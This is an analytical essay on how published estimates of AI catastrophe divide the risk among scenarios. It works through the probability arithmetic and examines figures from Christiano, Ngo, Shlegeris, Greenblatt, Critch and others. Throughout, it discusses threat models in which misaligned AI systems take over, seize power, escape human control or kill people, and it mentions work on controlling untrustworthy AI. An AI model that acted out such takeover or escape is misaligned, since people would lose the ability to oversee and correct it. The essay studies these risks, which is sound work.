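# How published estimates of AI catastrophe divide the risk among scenarios

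## What a breakdown contains and the arithmetic it must obey

An estimate of AI catastrophe, usually called p(doom), is a probability that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a disaster of similar severity. Expert surveys, forecasting panels and individual researchers have all published such estimates. Many give only the overall probability, or total. Others give a breakdown, which divides the total into smaller probabilities for different scenarios, such as AI systems seizing power or terrorists using AI to make a weapon.

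Suppose two people, Maria and Tom, both put the total risk of AI catastrophe at 20%. Maria means that AI systems will take over and everyone will die. Tom means any permanently bad future that AI brings about, including ones in which people live on in comfort but have lost all say over what happens to them. Their beliefs may still be far apart, since Tom might put only 4% on extinction by takeover.

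People can just as easily seem to disagree when they expect roughly the same outcome. A commenter on *Stop talking about p(doom)*, an essay that Isaac King posted in January 2024, imagined a conversation between Alice, whose p(doom) is 90%, and Bob, whose p(doom) is 5%. Alice means disempowerment, a future in which humans survive without power, while Bob means extinction. Bob also considers disempowerment very likely (95%) but accepts it in exchange for having AI. Alice wrongly concludes that they disagree about what will happen.

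In the LessWrong discussion *Yudkowsky on don't use p(doom)*, one participant listed several events that p(doom) could mean, including AI takeover, human extinction, human extinction due to AI takeover, and the loss of all value in the future. The participant expected their probabilities to be "pretty different". The post *Taboo P(doom)* similarly criticizes the term for conflating extinction with disempowerment, and traces the confusion to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose notion of existential catastrophe covers both.

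### Routes and outcomes

Extinction is an outcome, while takeover is a causal path that might lead to it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) draws much the same distinction by sorting risks separately by cause and by severity. The causes are misuse, misalignment (AI systems pursue goals that people did not intend) and systemic effects that no single actor planned. The severity scale runs from harm to individuals up to existential risks, from which humanity could never recover its full potential. Just below the top are catastrophes that affect roughly a tenth of the world's population but still allow recovery.

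Published breakdowns often use more specific routes than these. In an AI takeover, AI systems that do not share human values come to govern the world against human wishes. *Scenarios and supporting arguments*, a wiki page from the research group AI Impacts, describes a takeover that can happen fast or slowly. The systems might devise a plan to destroy humanity at once, or they might accumulate social and economic power until they control the future.

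Loss of control means that people can no longer direct or stop AI systems, whether or not those systems take power, but usage varies. Most discussion of the term concerns takeover by capable, misaligned systems, according to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines it more broadly, to include both AI systems actively undermining control and people passively giving it up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) limits its main discussion to the active kind. Two estimates labelled "loss of control" can therefore differ in whether they include people gradually giving up control.

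In misuse, people deliberately use AI to cause harm, for example by designing a pathogen, and the AI may work as designed. In an AI-enabled human takeover, a person or small group also uses AI deliberately, but the aim is lasting control over everyone else. Coups have traditionally needed many conspirators, but *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes how a few people with privileged access to a company's most advanced system might do without them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers the extreme case, in which one country, company or person holds almost all global power. This would be existential only if it were permanent, which *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) treats as possible given AI's persuasive abilities, surveillance and autonomous weapons.

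A human takeover and an AI takeover could look very similar from the outside. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) compares a sudden AI takeover with the Chilean military coup of 1973, and the apparent difference is who organises the takeover.

AI might also lead to war between states or make a war far more destructive. Sources differ on which route war belongs to. Grey and Segerie put autonomous weapons under misuse, while AI Impacts has a separate scenario for destructive competition, in which rivals end up with a result none of them wanted.

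In gradual disempowerment, humans lose influence step by step, which requires neither a seizure of power nor an AI plot against them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on human work and thought. As AI replaces that work and thought, the dependence disappears. A state funded by taxes on AI profits, for instance, has little reason to represent citizens whose labour it no longer needs.

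All these routes matter to a total only if they end badly enough. The usual threshold is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish three outcomes that would qualify:

- extinction, in which no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains;
- irreversible civilizational collapse, in which humans may survive but can never restore the capacities that a viable civilization needs;
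- permanent disempowerment, in which humans lose all meaningful influence over civilization for good, even if they are numerous and prosperous.

One route can lead to several of these. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder form of economic disempowerment, in which people stay rich but lose relative influence, and a harsher one, in which AI systems outcompete people for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs. They think extinction could follow. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, also discusses a version in which AI wears down economic and political systems until general collapse becomes more likely.

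### Three ways to divide a total

Every existential catastrophe has a route and an outcome, so a forecaster could in principle fill in a grid. The grid below uses three routes and invented numbers. We assume for now that each possible catastrophe belongs in exactly one cell.

| Route | Extinction | Irreversible collapse | Disempowerment of survivors | All outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 4% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
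| Misuse | 2% | 3% | 1% | 6% |
| Gradual disempowerment | 1% | 0% | 3% | 4% |
| All routes | 7% | 4% | 9% | 20% |

The right-hand column is a breakdown by route, and the bottom row is a breakdown by outcome. Both add up to 20%, but a reader can't work out one from the other. Someone who knows only that takeover has 10%, extinction has 7% and the total is 20% can say only that extinction by takeover is between 0% and 7%. The grid could describe Tom's beliefs but not Maria's. She has 20% in the top left cell alone, so her total across all kinds of catastrophe must be at least 20% and may be much higher.

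A breakdown by step follows a single route through time and asks how likely each stage is, given that the earlier stages have happened. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three factors that would have to be present for an active loss of control: AI systems able to undermine human control, a propensity to use that ability harmfully, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. Suppose, with invented values again, that a forecaster puts the ability at 50%, the propensity at 50% given the ability, and the opportunity at 80% given both. If the three together are enough, the chance of losing control is 20%. The forecaster then judges that half of such cases would end in a takeover and an existential catastrophe:

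0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.10

This is one way to reach the 10% for takeover in the grid. Forecasters add the probabilities of mutually exclusive routes and multiply the probabilities of successive steps. The steps need not be independent, as long as each probability takes the earlier steps as given. If the forecaster had estimated each step in isolation, multiplying the estimates would have implicitly assumed independence.

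Sienicki and Sienicki multiply the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe by the chance that humanity then reaches one of the three existential outcomes. They add a second term for existential outcomes without such a catastrophe, because humans could also lose their influence permanently that way. If the chance of a catastrophe is 30% and the chance that an existential outcome follows is 40%, the product is 12%. An 8% chance of an existential outcome without a catastrophe would bring the total to 20%.

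### How the parts combine

Parts are exclusive when no catastrophe belongs to two of them, and exhaustive when every catastrophe belongs to at least one. If both conditions hold, the total probability of catastrophe is the sum of the parts' probabilities. A forecaster can make a list exhaustive by adding an "other" category for whatever the named scenarios leave out. If that category strictly means "none of the above", it cannot overlap with the named scenarios, so its full probability is always added to the total.

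Exclusivity is harder to secure. A terrorist might instruct an AI system to escape human control, and the system might then take over. That case is both misuse and takeover. A forecaster who counts it under each heading and then adds the two has counted it twice, and the probability that belongs to both is the overlap. For two parts A and B, the correction is to subtract it:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

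With three parts, one subtracts the overlap of each pair from the sum, then adds back the probability that all three occur together, because the subtractions remove it entirely.

A reader who has the parts and knows nothing about the overlaps can still set limits:

largest part ≤ total ≤ sum of the parts, or 100% if the sum is greater

The total cannot be smaller than any of its parts. It sits at the lower limit when the largest part contains all the others, and equals the sum when the parts do not overlap at all. Anything more exact needs information about how the parts are related. One possible assumption is independence, which means that the occurrence of one part leaves the probabilities of the others unchanged. The total then follows from the chance that none of them happens:

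total = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

The grid's three route figures, 10% for AI takeover, 6% for misuse and 4% for gradual disempowerment, add up to a total of 20% if the routes are exclusive. If the routes are independent, the chance of escaping all three is 0.90 × 0.94 × 0.96, or about 81.2%, so the total is 18.8%. If they are fully nested, every catastrophe by misuse or gradual disempowerment also involves an AI takeover, perhaps because AI systems seize power at the end in each case, and the total is 10%. The same three figures are therefore compatible with totals that differ by a factor of two. Even partial information about the overlap narrows this range. For example, if a forecaster says that 2 of the 6 points for misuse are also cases of takeover and that nothing else overlaps, the total is 18%.

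In this example, independence gives nearly the same total as exclusivity because each route is unlikely, and two unlikely things seldom happen together (10% × 6% is 0.6%). With more likely routes, at 50%, 40% and 30%, the total is 50% under nesting and 79% under independence. At least some of these routes must overlap, because their sum is 120% and a probability cannot exceed 100%.

AI routes are probably not independent. Sienicki and Sienicki decline to assume independence, pointing out that competition may weaken safeguards and that misuse may involve autonomous systems. If weak safeguards make several routes likely in the same futures, those routes will coincide more often than independent ones would, and the total will tend to fall below 18.8%. However, humanity can go extinct only once, so a forecaster can define each part as the probability that its route causes extinction first. Parts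 defined this way are exclusive and add up to 20%, but only if the forecaster was using that definition when choosing the 10%, 6% and 4%.

### From a share to a probability

Instead of asking how likely a route is, one can ask how likely it is that the route was the cause, supposing that a catastrophe has happened. The answer is a conditional share. Multiplying it by the total gives the probability of a catastrophe by that route:

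P(catastrophe by the route) = P(route was the cause | catastrophe) × P(catastrophe)

The vertical bar means "given". If a forecaster puts the total probability of catastrophe at 20% and takeover's share at 50%, the probability of catastrophe by takeover is 10%. A second forecaster who gives takeover the same share but puts the total at 2% arrives at 1%. Because the same share can produce a tenfold difference in probability, readers can infer little about how likely a scenario is from a list of shares without a total.

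The probability that takeover was the cause, given a catastrophe, is a share of the total risk. It differs from the probability that a takeover, if one happens, ends in catastrophe, which is one step in a chain of conditional probabilities.

Shares can also show that routes overlap. The table below gives each route's share in the example under the three assumptions, counting a catastrophe that fits two routes toward both.

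| Relation between the routes | Total | Takeover | Misuse | Gradual disempowerment | Sum of shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full nesting | 10% | 100% | 60% | 40% | 200% |
| Independence | 18.8% | 53% | 32% | 21% | 106% |
| Exclusivity | 20% | 50% | 30% | 20% | 100% |

If the shares sum to more than 100%, the routes overlap, and if they sum to less, some catastrophes follow none of the named routes. A sum of exactly 100% doesn't rule out either problem, since an overlap and a gap may cancel out. If a questionnaire requires shares to add up to 100%, each respondent has to decide privately how to classify a catastrophe that fits more than one route, such as one in which a terrorist uses an AI that escapes human control.

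### What must match before anyone adds

Sienicki and Sienicki note that estimates with different conditions, time horizons or definitions of the outcome cannot be combined directly, so these formulas apply only when all three match. The probabilities must also come from the same judge.

The figures in a breakdown must all refer to the same overall event. A 5% chance of a disaster that affects a tenth of humanity should not be added to a 5% chance of extinction, because people could recover from the disaster. Two existential outcomes may also overlap. If "permanent loss of human influence" includes extinction, as it may on a broad definition, someone who gives it 16% and extinction 7% has a combined figure of 16%, because the 16% already includes the 7%. The grid avoids this overlap by counting disempowerment only among survivors. According to King, some people also use p(doom) for nuclear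 war and climate change, so their totals do not measure AI risk alone.

The figures must also share a horizon, the date or period within which the catastrophe must happen to count. King's examples of what people mean by p(doom) include death by AI within 5 to 10 years and within 80 to 200 years. A probability can only stay level or grow as its horizon lengthens. If two routes are exclusive, adding a takeover figure for 2100 to a misuse figure for 2040 may therefore give a total that is too low for 2100 and too high for 2040.

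Many estimates are conditional, most often on someone building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly human ability across most intellectual tasks. If the chance of catastrophe given AGI is 20%, and AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within the horizon, the overall risk is 10% plus any risk from futures without AGI. People can easily forget the condition when they repeat the number. In the *Yudkowsky on don't use p(doom)* discussion, one participant objected to asking for p(doom) on the assumption that developers build superintelligence soon with present techniques. The participant argued that the techniques will have changed by then and that people will mistake the answer for a forecast of what will actually happen.

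The fourth requirement is that the estimates come from the same person or group, because the rules of probability apply to one set of beliefs at a time. If Maria gives takeover 10% and Tom gives misuse 6%, the sum of 16% is neither person's estimate of the total. Maria may think misuse is negligible, and Tom may count as misuse some cases that Maria counts as takeover. Even when every member of a group answers every question, the median answers for the parts may not add up to the median answer for the whole.

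## Paul Christiano's estimates, divided by outcome

In April 2023 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had led alignment work at OpenAI, posted a list of his probabilities for several kinds of bad outcome from AI. Because the figures all come from one person at one time, readers can add and subtract them without mixing different people's beliefs. Christiano explained in the comments that he wrote the list because people had misread a few numbers he quoted on a podcast. He probably meant the technology podcast Bankless, where he had just discussed a "full-blown A.I. takeover scenario" (Fortune, 2023).

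Christiano says people often ask him how likely a really bad outcome is, and the answer depends on which version of the question they mean. He separates dying from having a bad future because he sees a good chance that AI systems take over without killing everyone. He gives three main estimates and divides each into parts.

| Event | Probability | Time limit in the wording |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | None |
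| – by AI systems that humans build | 15% | None |
| – by smarter AI that those systems build | 7% | "some day further down the line" |
| Most humans die | 20% | Within 10 years of building powerful AI |
| – because of an AI takeover | 11% | None of its own |
| – for other reasons, such as war or terrorism | 9% | As a direct result of building AI, or shortly afterwards |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future | 46% | Within 10 years of building powerful AI |
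| – through AI takeover | 22% | None |
| – through additional extinction | 9% | As above |
| – in some other way | 15% | During a period of accelerated technological change |

Christiano defines powerful AI as AI that can make human labour obsolete. His 15% estimate for a takeover by human-built systems includes any takeover that happens before human cognitive work is basically obsolete.

### How the 46% is built

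The largest figure is a sum of three parts:

22% + 9% + 15% = 46%

The last 15% covers futures that people ruin without an AI takeover or mass death. Christiano's examples are "driving ourselves crazy, creating a permanent dystopia, making unwise commitments". One commenter was surprised that he rated this danger as roughly comparable to takeover, and thought it might deserve more attention because so few people work on it. Someone suggested in reply that it would be harder to influence, because people would already have a huge amount of superhuman AI labour to draw on by then.

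The first two headline figures, 22% for takeover and 20% for mass death, overlap because both include the 11% for takeovers that kill most humans. The probability of a takeover, mass death or both is therefore 22% + 20% − 11% = 31%. Christiano avoids counting the 11% twice by including only the remaining 9% of the mass-death figure in his 46% total. Adding the three headline figures would give 88%, nearly twice that total.

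His numbers also fit into a small grid of routes and outcomes, if every takeover falls within the ten years.

| | Most humans die within 10 years | Most humans survive that long | All outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 11% | 11% | 22% |
| No AI takeover | 9% | 15% | 24% |
| All routes | 20% | 26% | 46% |

Slightly more than half of the 46% involves no AI takeover, and in more than half of it most people are still alive ten years after powerful AI is built. Someone who saw only the 46% could easily mistake it for the probability that AI systems seize power or that most people die, but it is about twice Christiano's estimate for either outcome.

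Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, asked what short phrase would describe the 46%. He had been using "AI risk" and similar terms, but he gathered that Christiano would not attribute most of this probability to AI itself. For example, if a war breaks out because technology is changing too fast, AI may have sped up the change without killing people itself. Dai had also assumed that Christiano's figure was closer to 20% than to 50%. A figure near 20% would have been about right for takeover alone.

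### Ten years from when?

Christiano's estimates imply that an AI takeover has at least a 50% chance of killing most humans, since he gives takeover a probability of 22% and mass death through takeover 11%. A commenter pointed out that the chance could be higher than 50%. The 11% is part of the 20% estimate, which covers only deaths within ten years of powerful AI, while the 22% has no deadline. Takeovers that kill most people later than that count toward the 22% but not the 11%. If these later deaths had a probability of 3%, a figure the commenter chose purely as an illustration, the chance of mass death given takeover would be (11% + 3%) / 22%, or about 64%.

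The same mismatch could make the 46% too high. That figure has a ten-year limit, but it includes the full 22% for takeover, which also covers takeovers "further down the line". A commenter asked whether the takeovers also had to happen within ten years. Christiano replied that he thought almost all of the takeover probability fell within ten years, and that he had not drawn the distinction because his views were not precise enough for it.

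This reply largely settles the problem with the 46%. It helps less with the 50% because it gives the timing of the takeovers but not of the deaths. For example, AI systems could take over in the eighth year, and most deaths could follow in the twelfth.

Some takeovers by human-built AI could happen before AI makes human labour obsolete, and therefore before the ten-year period begins. Christiano presumably counts these too, since his total includes the full 22%.

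The ten-year period also has no fixed dates. Later in 2023, Patel summarised Christiano's timelines in *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover* as a 15% chance by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040. If these refer to roughly the AI whose arrival begins the ten years, Christiano thought the period would more likely than not end after 2050. His 20% for mass death is therefore much higher than his probability of mass death by 2050 would have been.

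A commenter ran into this difficulty when comparing Christiano with Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. By the commenter's account, Buterin put his p(doom) at about 12% and extinction by 2050 at 9% or more, so extinction by 2050 made up at least three quarters of his total. For Christiano, that share could be at most 43% (20% / 46%). The commenter guessed that fewer than 70% of the cases in which most humans die would be full extinction, which lowers the share to about 30%. It could be lower still, because Christiano's estimate covers the ten years after powerful AI arrives, and so could include extinctions after 2050, such as one in 2054 caused by AI that arrived in 2045.

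### Mass death, extinction and ruin

Christiano said that by "most humans" he meant more than half, and that the 20% is also fairly close to the fraction of humanity he expects to be killed on average. However, his breakdown of the 46% labels the 9% for deaths without takeover "additional extinction probability". A war that killed 60% of humanity would kill most humans without causing extinction.

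Christiano acknowledged the slip, saying he had implicitly assumed that the two probabilities were very similar. He still thought this was "kind of close to true" but wasn't sure exactly what his view was. The difference matters because humanity might recover from a war that killed 60% of people, in which case its future would not be irreversibly ruined. If humanity recovered in all of these cases, the total would fall from 46% to 37%. The takeover figure doesn't have this problem, because he counts every takeover as an irreversible failure, however many people survive.

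Christiano expects many people to survive. One commenter inferred from his estimates that he must foresee either a slow transition in which humans are still useful or AI systems partly aligned with human values. Christiano answered that survival depends mainly on AI systems caring a little about humans, which he found plausible for several reasons, though he had not thought deeply about the question. Whether the chance that everyone dies is 10%, 50% or 90% makes little difference to his priorities, because a world run by AI systems that hardly care about people looks bad to him regardless.

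Another reader objected that a future could be neither good nor irreversibly ruined. For example, AI could help an immortal dictator rule for a thousand years, after which humanity gets another chance. This would be terrible but not permanent, so it would fall outside the 46%. The remaining 54% is therefore not Christiano's probability of a good future.

### How precise the numbers are

Christiano asked readers to treat his percentages as having "0.5 significant figures", which is less precision than it takes to tell 20% from 30%. His answers also change from day to day without his learning anything new, and he might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. The 46% looks exact only because it is a sum of other guesses, and rounding it to "50%", as later lists do, loses almost no information.

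A commenter suggested that Christiano report the average of his answers, perhaps with a range containing 90% of them. The range would show readers how much his answers vary, but it would not make his judgment better informed.

Christiano wrote that only the 15% for takeover by AI that humans build had any real connection to his job. He didn't recommend deferring to that figure, and still less to the others, which he had only thought about "a bit in passing". Those others (7%, 9% and 15%) add up to 31%, so about two thirds of his 46% total consists of guesses he particularly warned readers not to rely on.

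The relationships between the figures are more reliable than the figures themselves. If Christiano halved every number, takeover and mass death would still overlap, and a large share of his total would still come from futures that people ruin without an AI takeover.

### If nobody tried to prevent a takeover

The figures take into account that people will do their best to prevent disaster. A commenter proposed first estimating how likely a catastrophe is if AI governance is absent or mostly ineffective, and then how likely the world is to respond well. The commenter put the first probability at 95% or more and hesitated to put a number on the second.

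Christiano first answered that takeover had perhaps a 50% chance with no policy effort to avoid it, compared with 22% given realistic efforts. He then corrected himself, saying that the 50% was for takeover by AI systems that humans build and should be compared with his unconditional 15%. If nobody ever tried to prevent takeover, and later generations of AI also counted, he thought an eventual takeover might be 80–90% likely, provided nothing else went wrong first.

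By these estimates, the efforts Christiano expects people to make would remove about 35 of the 50 percentage points. But he doubted that "no effort" was a fully coherent condition. He thought the problem might be easy enough for companies to solve just because they want a good product, or because their employees and managers are somewhat worried. It is hard to say whether such work counts as an effort to avoid takeover, or to separate voluntary measures from government regulation. In his version of the hypothetical, companies would still sell AI to police forces and armies, which would use it to enforce the law and win wars, but governments would pass no major new laws against AI. Someone who defined "no effort" differently could reach a different number while agreeing with him about AI.

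The commenter's 95% turned out to be conditional on a different assumption, that people do try but their measures are insufficient for the actual danger. Barring luck, insufficient measures lead to catastrophe almost by definition, so a figure near 100% is unsurprising. It is harder to estimate how likely the measures are to be insufficient.

Still, Christiano saw a real disagreement behind the two numbers. He felt he had very little idea how serious the takeover problem would be, and he was unpersuaded by the arguments that takeover would happen by default. He said that someone confident that the problem is real and hard to fix might reasonably double his takeover probabilities.

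### Two other estimates from the discussion

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, replied with a breakdown of his own: 24% for takeover, 31% for doom, 36% for a fine outcome and 33% for something that doesn't fit his categories. The figures add up to more than 100% because doom includes takeover. Ngo listed his assumptions without showing the calculation, but the following steps reproduce all four results:

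1. He sets aside 33% for futures that fit none of his categories, which leaves 67%.
2. He gives existentially bad misuse 10% of what remains, or 6.7%, which leaves 60.3%.
3. He thinks it 60% likely that people solve alignment before AI systems become able to take over the world, and 40% likely that takeover comes first. This divides the 60.3% into 36.2% for a fine outcome and 24.1% for takeover.
4. Takeover and misuse together come to 30.8%, which he rounds to 31%.

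Unlike the usual "other" category, the one to which Ngo assigns 33% includes both good and bad futures. His total probability of a bad outcome could therefore be anywhere from 31% to 64%.

Ngo and Christiano nearly agree about takeover (24% and 22%). Ngo thought that many people would live reasonable lives in about half of his takeover scenarios, and put the chance of everyone dying at 15–20%. They differ mainly over catastrophes without takeover, to which Ngo gives about 7% and Christiano 24%. Ngo explained that he considers the world very robust and thinks derailing it would take active effort. Christiano answered, and Ngo agreed, that the world is reasonably robust against extinction but not against takeover or other failures that no outside feedback would correct.

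The gap that remained after that exchange may come partly from differences in their categories. Christiano's 9% for mass death without takeover is close to Ngo's 7% for misuse. His other 15%, for permanent dystopias and unwise commitments, has no clear counterpart in Ngo's list, and some of those futures would presumably fall in Ngo's unclassified 33%. Ngo suspected that the similarity between their other numbers mostly showed how uninformative explicit probabilities are on this subject.

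Wei Dai gave 80–90% for the broad event that Christiano put at 46%. He didn't divide his figure, so readers can't tell whether he was more worried than Christiano about takeover, mass death or people ruining the future by themselves. If he disagreed with Christiano only about the last of these, he must have put it at about 49–59%, compared with Christiano's 15%.

### What Christiano has said since

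In September 2026 Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if developers build it without more robust alignment, and that in that case "most people could die". The longer quotations in Mint's *After Anthropic's Jacob Coxon, OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns* also contain no percentage for either the loss of control or the deaths that could follow. However, La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026) reports second-hand that in September he put catastrophic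 loss of control at 15% over three years.

He went further in November in the Hinton Lectures, a series of public talks in Toronto. In the transcript, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he calls the risk of an AI takeover within three years high. He says the chance of takeover would be "something like a coin flip" if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hopes the actual probability is much lower, but considers it exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses. He also stresses that no quantitative model supports any such number.

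Around the same time, Christiano said that the risk over the next year was more like 10% than 1%, and significantly higher than 10% if developers go ahead at full speed without precautions that would slow them down (quoted in thezvi, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*).

These statements are hard to compare with the 2023 list, even where the numbers match. The 15% from 2023 was for takeover by human-built AI at any time, while the 15% that La Nouvelle Tribune reports was for loss of control within three years. If the two events are roughly the same, the later estimate is far more pessimistic, because it assigns to three years the same probability that Christiano had once assigned to the whole future.

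The coin flip resembles his earlier 50% estimate for takeover if no one tries to prevent it. But developing AI in the fastest and easiest way isn't necessarily the same as making no effort to prevent takeover, and he didn't explicitly say that the three-year limit applied to the coin flip.

His more recent numbers may not be entirely consistent either. If the risk over one year is about 10%, a risk of 15% over three years leaves only about 5% for the second and third years, yet in the lectures he says that much of the three-year risk lies beyond the next six to twelve months. His estimate may have risen between September and November, since he told Patel that two developments in the previous two months had greatly changed his view of how fast AI could advance. He may also have meant "more like 10% than 1%" only as an order of magnitude.

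All these newer figures concern takeover or loss of control, so they don't update his 20% for mass death or his 46% for a ruined future. In the first lecture, he says it is "reasonably likely" that many people would die during a takeover or shortly afterwards, and that an AI accident is the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. He doesn't give a percentage for either claim.

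## Totals that name one route or none

Few people divide their estimates as finely as Christiano did. Most give a single number, and readers have to work out from the wording which catastrophes it covers.

### Takeover within ten years, extinction within 300

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an organisation that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, has given a figure for takeover alone. In 2026 a commenter on an online forum asked him how likely human extinction was in the next ten years. Shlegeris replied that the chance of an AI takeover in that period was "like 35%". He mostly agreed with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt about what would happen afterwards. Greenblatt had published rough guesses about this in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*.

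Greenblatt supposes that misaligned AI systems have seized effectively all power, and asks how many people die as a result. He expects about half of the people then living to die, on average, and thinks there is about a 25% chance that everyone does. Multiplying this by Shlegeris's figure gives a probability of extinction through takeover:

0.35 × 0.25 ≈ 0.09

The 9% multiplies Shlegeris's estimate by Greenblatt's, which Shlegeris endorsed only loosely. Shlegeris's estimate covers takeovers in the next ten years, whereas Greenblatt's counts any extinction that a takeover causes within 300 years. The product is therefore the probability of a takeover in the next decade that eventually leads to extinction. The commenter had asked about extinction within the decade. On these numbers, the probability of extinction through takeover in that period is at most 9%, and probably lower because some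 of the deaths would come later. The risk of extinction from other causes would have to be added.

Greenblatt counts people as dead if AI changes them into very different people without their informed consent, for example by rewiring their brains to approve of the change. Some of the 9% could therefore be futures in which human bodies are still alive. His definition of takeover excludes cases in which AI systems gain power by trading with people and largely keep their side of the bargain. Shlegeris may have had a looser definition in mind when he said 35%.

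The 25% is itself a sum of smaller guesses, which divide extinction after a takeover by the cause of death.

| Cause of death after a takeover | Chance that it kills everyone | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
| AI industry expands and destroys what people need to live | 15% | About 30% of people die on average |
| AI systems actively want to kill people or alter them | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| Killing people helps AI systems to gain or keep power | 5%, if industry has not already caused extinction | About 25% of people die on average, under the same condition |

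Greenblatt thinks AI systems with full power and no reason to keep people alive would kill everyone, probably as a by-product of industry, which might, for instance, boil the oceans. But he estimates that sparing people would take less than a billionth of the resources the systems could eventually use, so even a very weak motive could be enough. He puts the chance that such a motive exists at about 85%, either because the AI systems care slightly about people or because someone else, perhaps an alien civilization, would reward them for sparing people. If it does exist, he thinks the chance that it would be sufficient is about 80%. Multiplying the two gives a roughly 70% chance that people are spared, which he raises a little to allow for stronger motives and for AI systems that don't want rapid industrial growth.

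The three chances of extinction add up to about 24%, which he rounds to about 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die, which adds 26 percentage points and brings the average death toll to about half of humanity.

People who give similar probabilities of takeover could still give very different probabilities of extinction. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes put the chance that AI systems would care about people even a little at 10–15% at most. If everyone dies when the systems don't care, as Greenblatt assumes, extinction is at least 85% likely after a takeover. Shlegeris's 35% chance of takeover would then imply about a 30% chance of extinction instead of 9%.

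Another writer, comparing their own estimate with Greenblatt's, gave a 29% chance that superintelligence kills everyone or leaves only a tiny number of people in zoo-like conditions, and a further 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people. The writer calculated that about 89% of people would die, on average, in a takeover. That figure fits if both outcomes count as takeovers and about half of humanity dies in the second. The writer's probability of takeover would then be 37%, almost the same as Shlegeris's, but more than three quarters of that probability is for extinction or near-extinction.

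Greenblatt doesn't think moderate disagreements about the death toll should change what people do, because survivors of a takeover would still have lost control of the future. That is a reason to publish a figure for takeover and leave the number of deaths vague, but anyone who reads the 35% for takeover as a probability of extinction will be badly misled.

Shlegeris's figure has also changed. In an earlier talk, *The current alignment plan and how we might improve it*, he put the chance of takeover at 10–20%, down from a much higher estimate. He didn't say what period the 10–20% covered. If it covered takeover at any time, his estimate has risen by more than the difference between the two numbers, since the 35% covers only ten years.

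An estimate of extinction risk can just as easily hide a view about takeover. A questioner who understood the AI researcher Joshua Achiam to put the chance of misaligned AGI killing everyone by 2032 at about one in a million asked him why the number was so low. Achiam might expect AGI to arrive later, expect it to be too weak to take over, or think that misalignment would cause only lesser problems. He might also think that AI systems could well take over but would leave some people alive. All four views are compatible with an estimate of one in a million, but he would be far more worried if he held the last one.

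### Misaligned AI and everything else

Some people give one figure for misaligned AI and another for a different route. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book, argues that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would cause human extinction. A reviewer of the book defined p(doom) as the odds of misaligned AI "killing or disempowering everyone" and put it at 2.6% by multiplying the probabilities of several steps. The reviewer also gave "maybe about 8%" to AI being used to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways in the near future.

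If the two parts don't overlap, as "in other ways" suggests, they add up to 10.6%, and about three quarters of that total falls outside what the reviewer calls p(doom). The reviewer compares the 2.6% with other people's figures, such as about 10% from the philosopher Toby Ord and 20% from the researcher Carl Shulman, but doesn't say which routes those figures cover. If they include misuse, they should be compared with a number closer to 10.6%, which would remove much of the apparent disagreement with Ord.

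The outcome that the 2.6% refers to is also unclear. The definition includes disempowerment, but the reviewer elsewhere calls the 2.6% a probability of extinction, and the last step in the calculation is whether AI would be able to kill everyone. AI systems that lacked this ability might still take permanent control. A commenter suggested that present training methods might produce AI systems that care about people enough to keep them alive but not enough to give them a meaningful share of the future. The 2.6% could therefore be too low for the event the reviewer defined, even if every step in the calculation is right.

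Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, divided a much larger total in 2024. He thought humanity had about an 85% chance of extinction:

- 35% that people lose control of one of the first few AGI systems in a way that leads to extinction;
- an additional 50% that people gradually cede control of the Earth to AI after that stage, and die out as a result.

He calls the second process industrial dehumanization. In this process, AI automates mining, construction, manufacturing and other industries until machines can sustain an economy without people. Industries that serve only people, such as farming and health care, decline. Eventually, pollution, lack of resources or armed conflict kills everyone.

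A commenter asked whether these two kinds of extinction overlapped. Critch replied that if people lose control first and machine industry then kills them, he counts the case only under loss of control, because by then people can no longer prevent their extinction. The 50% covers only extinctions without a prior loss of control. He had meant the word "additional" to make this clear, since "one does not generally add probabilities unless the underlying events are disjoint". He needs this rule because the physical cause of death may be the same on both routes. In Greenblatt's guesses, industrial expansion is also the most likely cause of extinction after a takeover.

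Because the 50% is "additional", it is a share of all possible futures, including those in which people have already lost control. To reach 85%, Critch must therefore think that dehumanization has about a 77% chance of causing extinction if loss of control does not (50% / 65%). A reader who took the 50% as the chance for those who get through the first stage would calculate a total of about 68% (35% + 0.5 × 65%).

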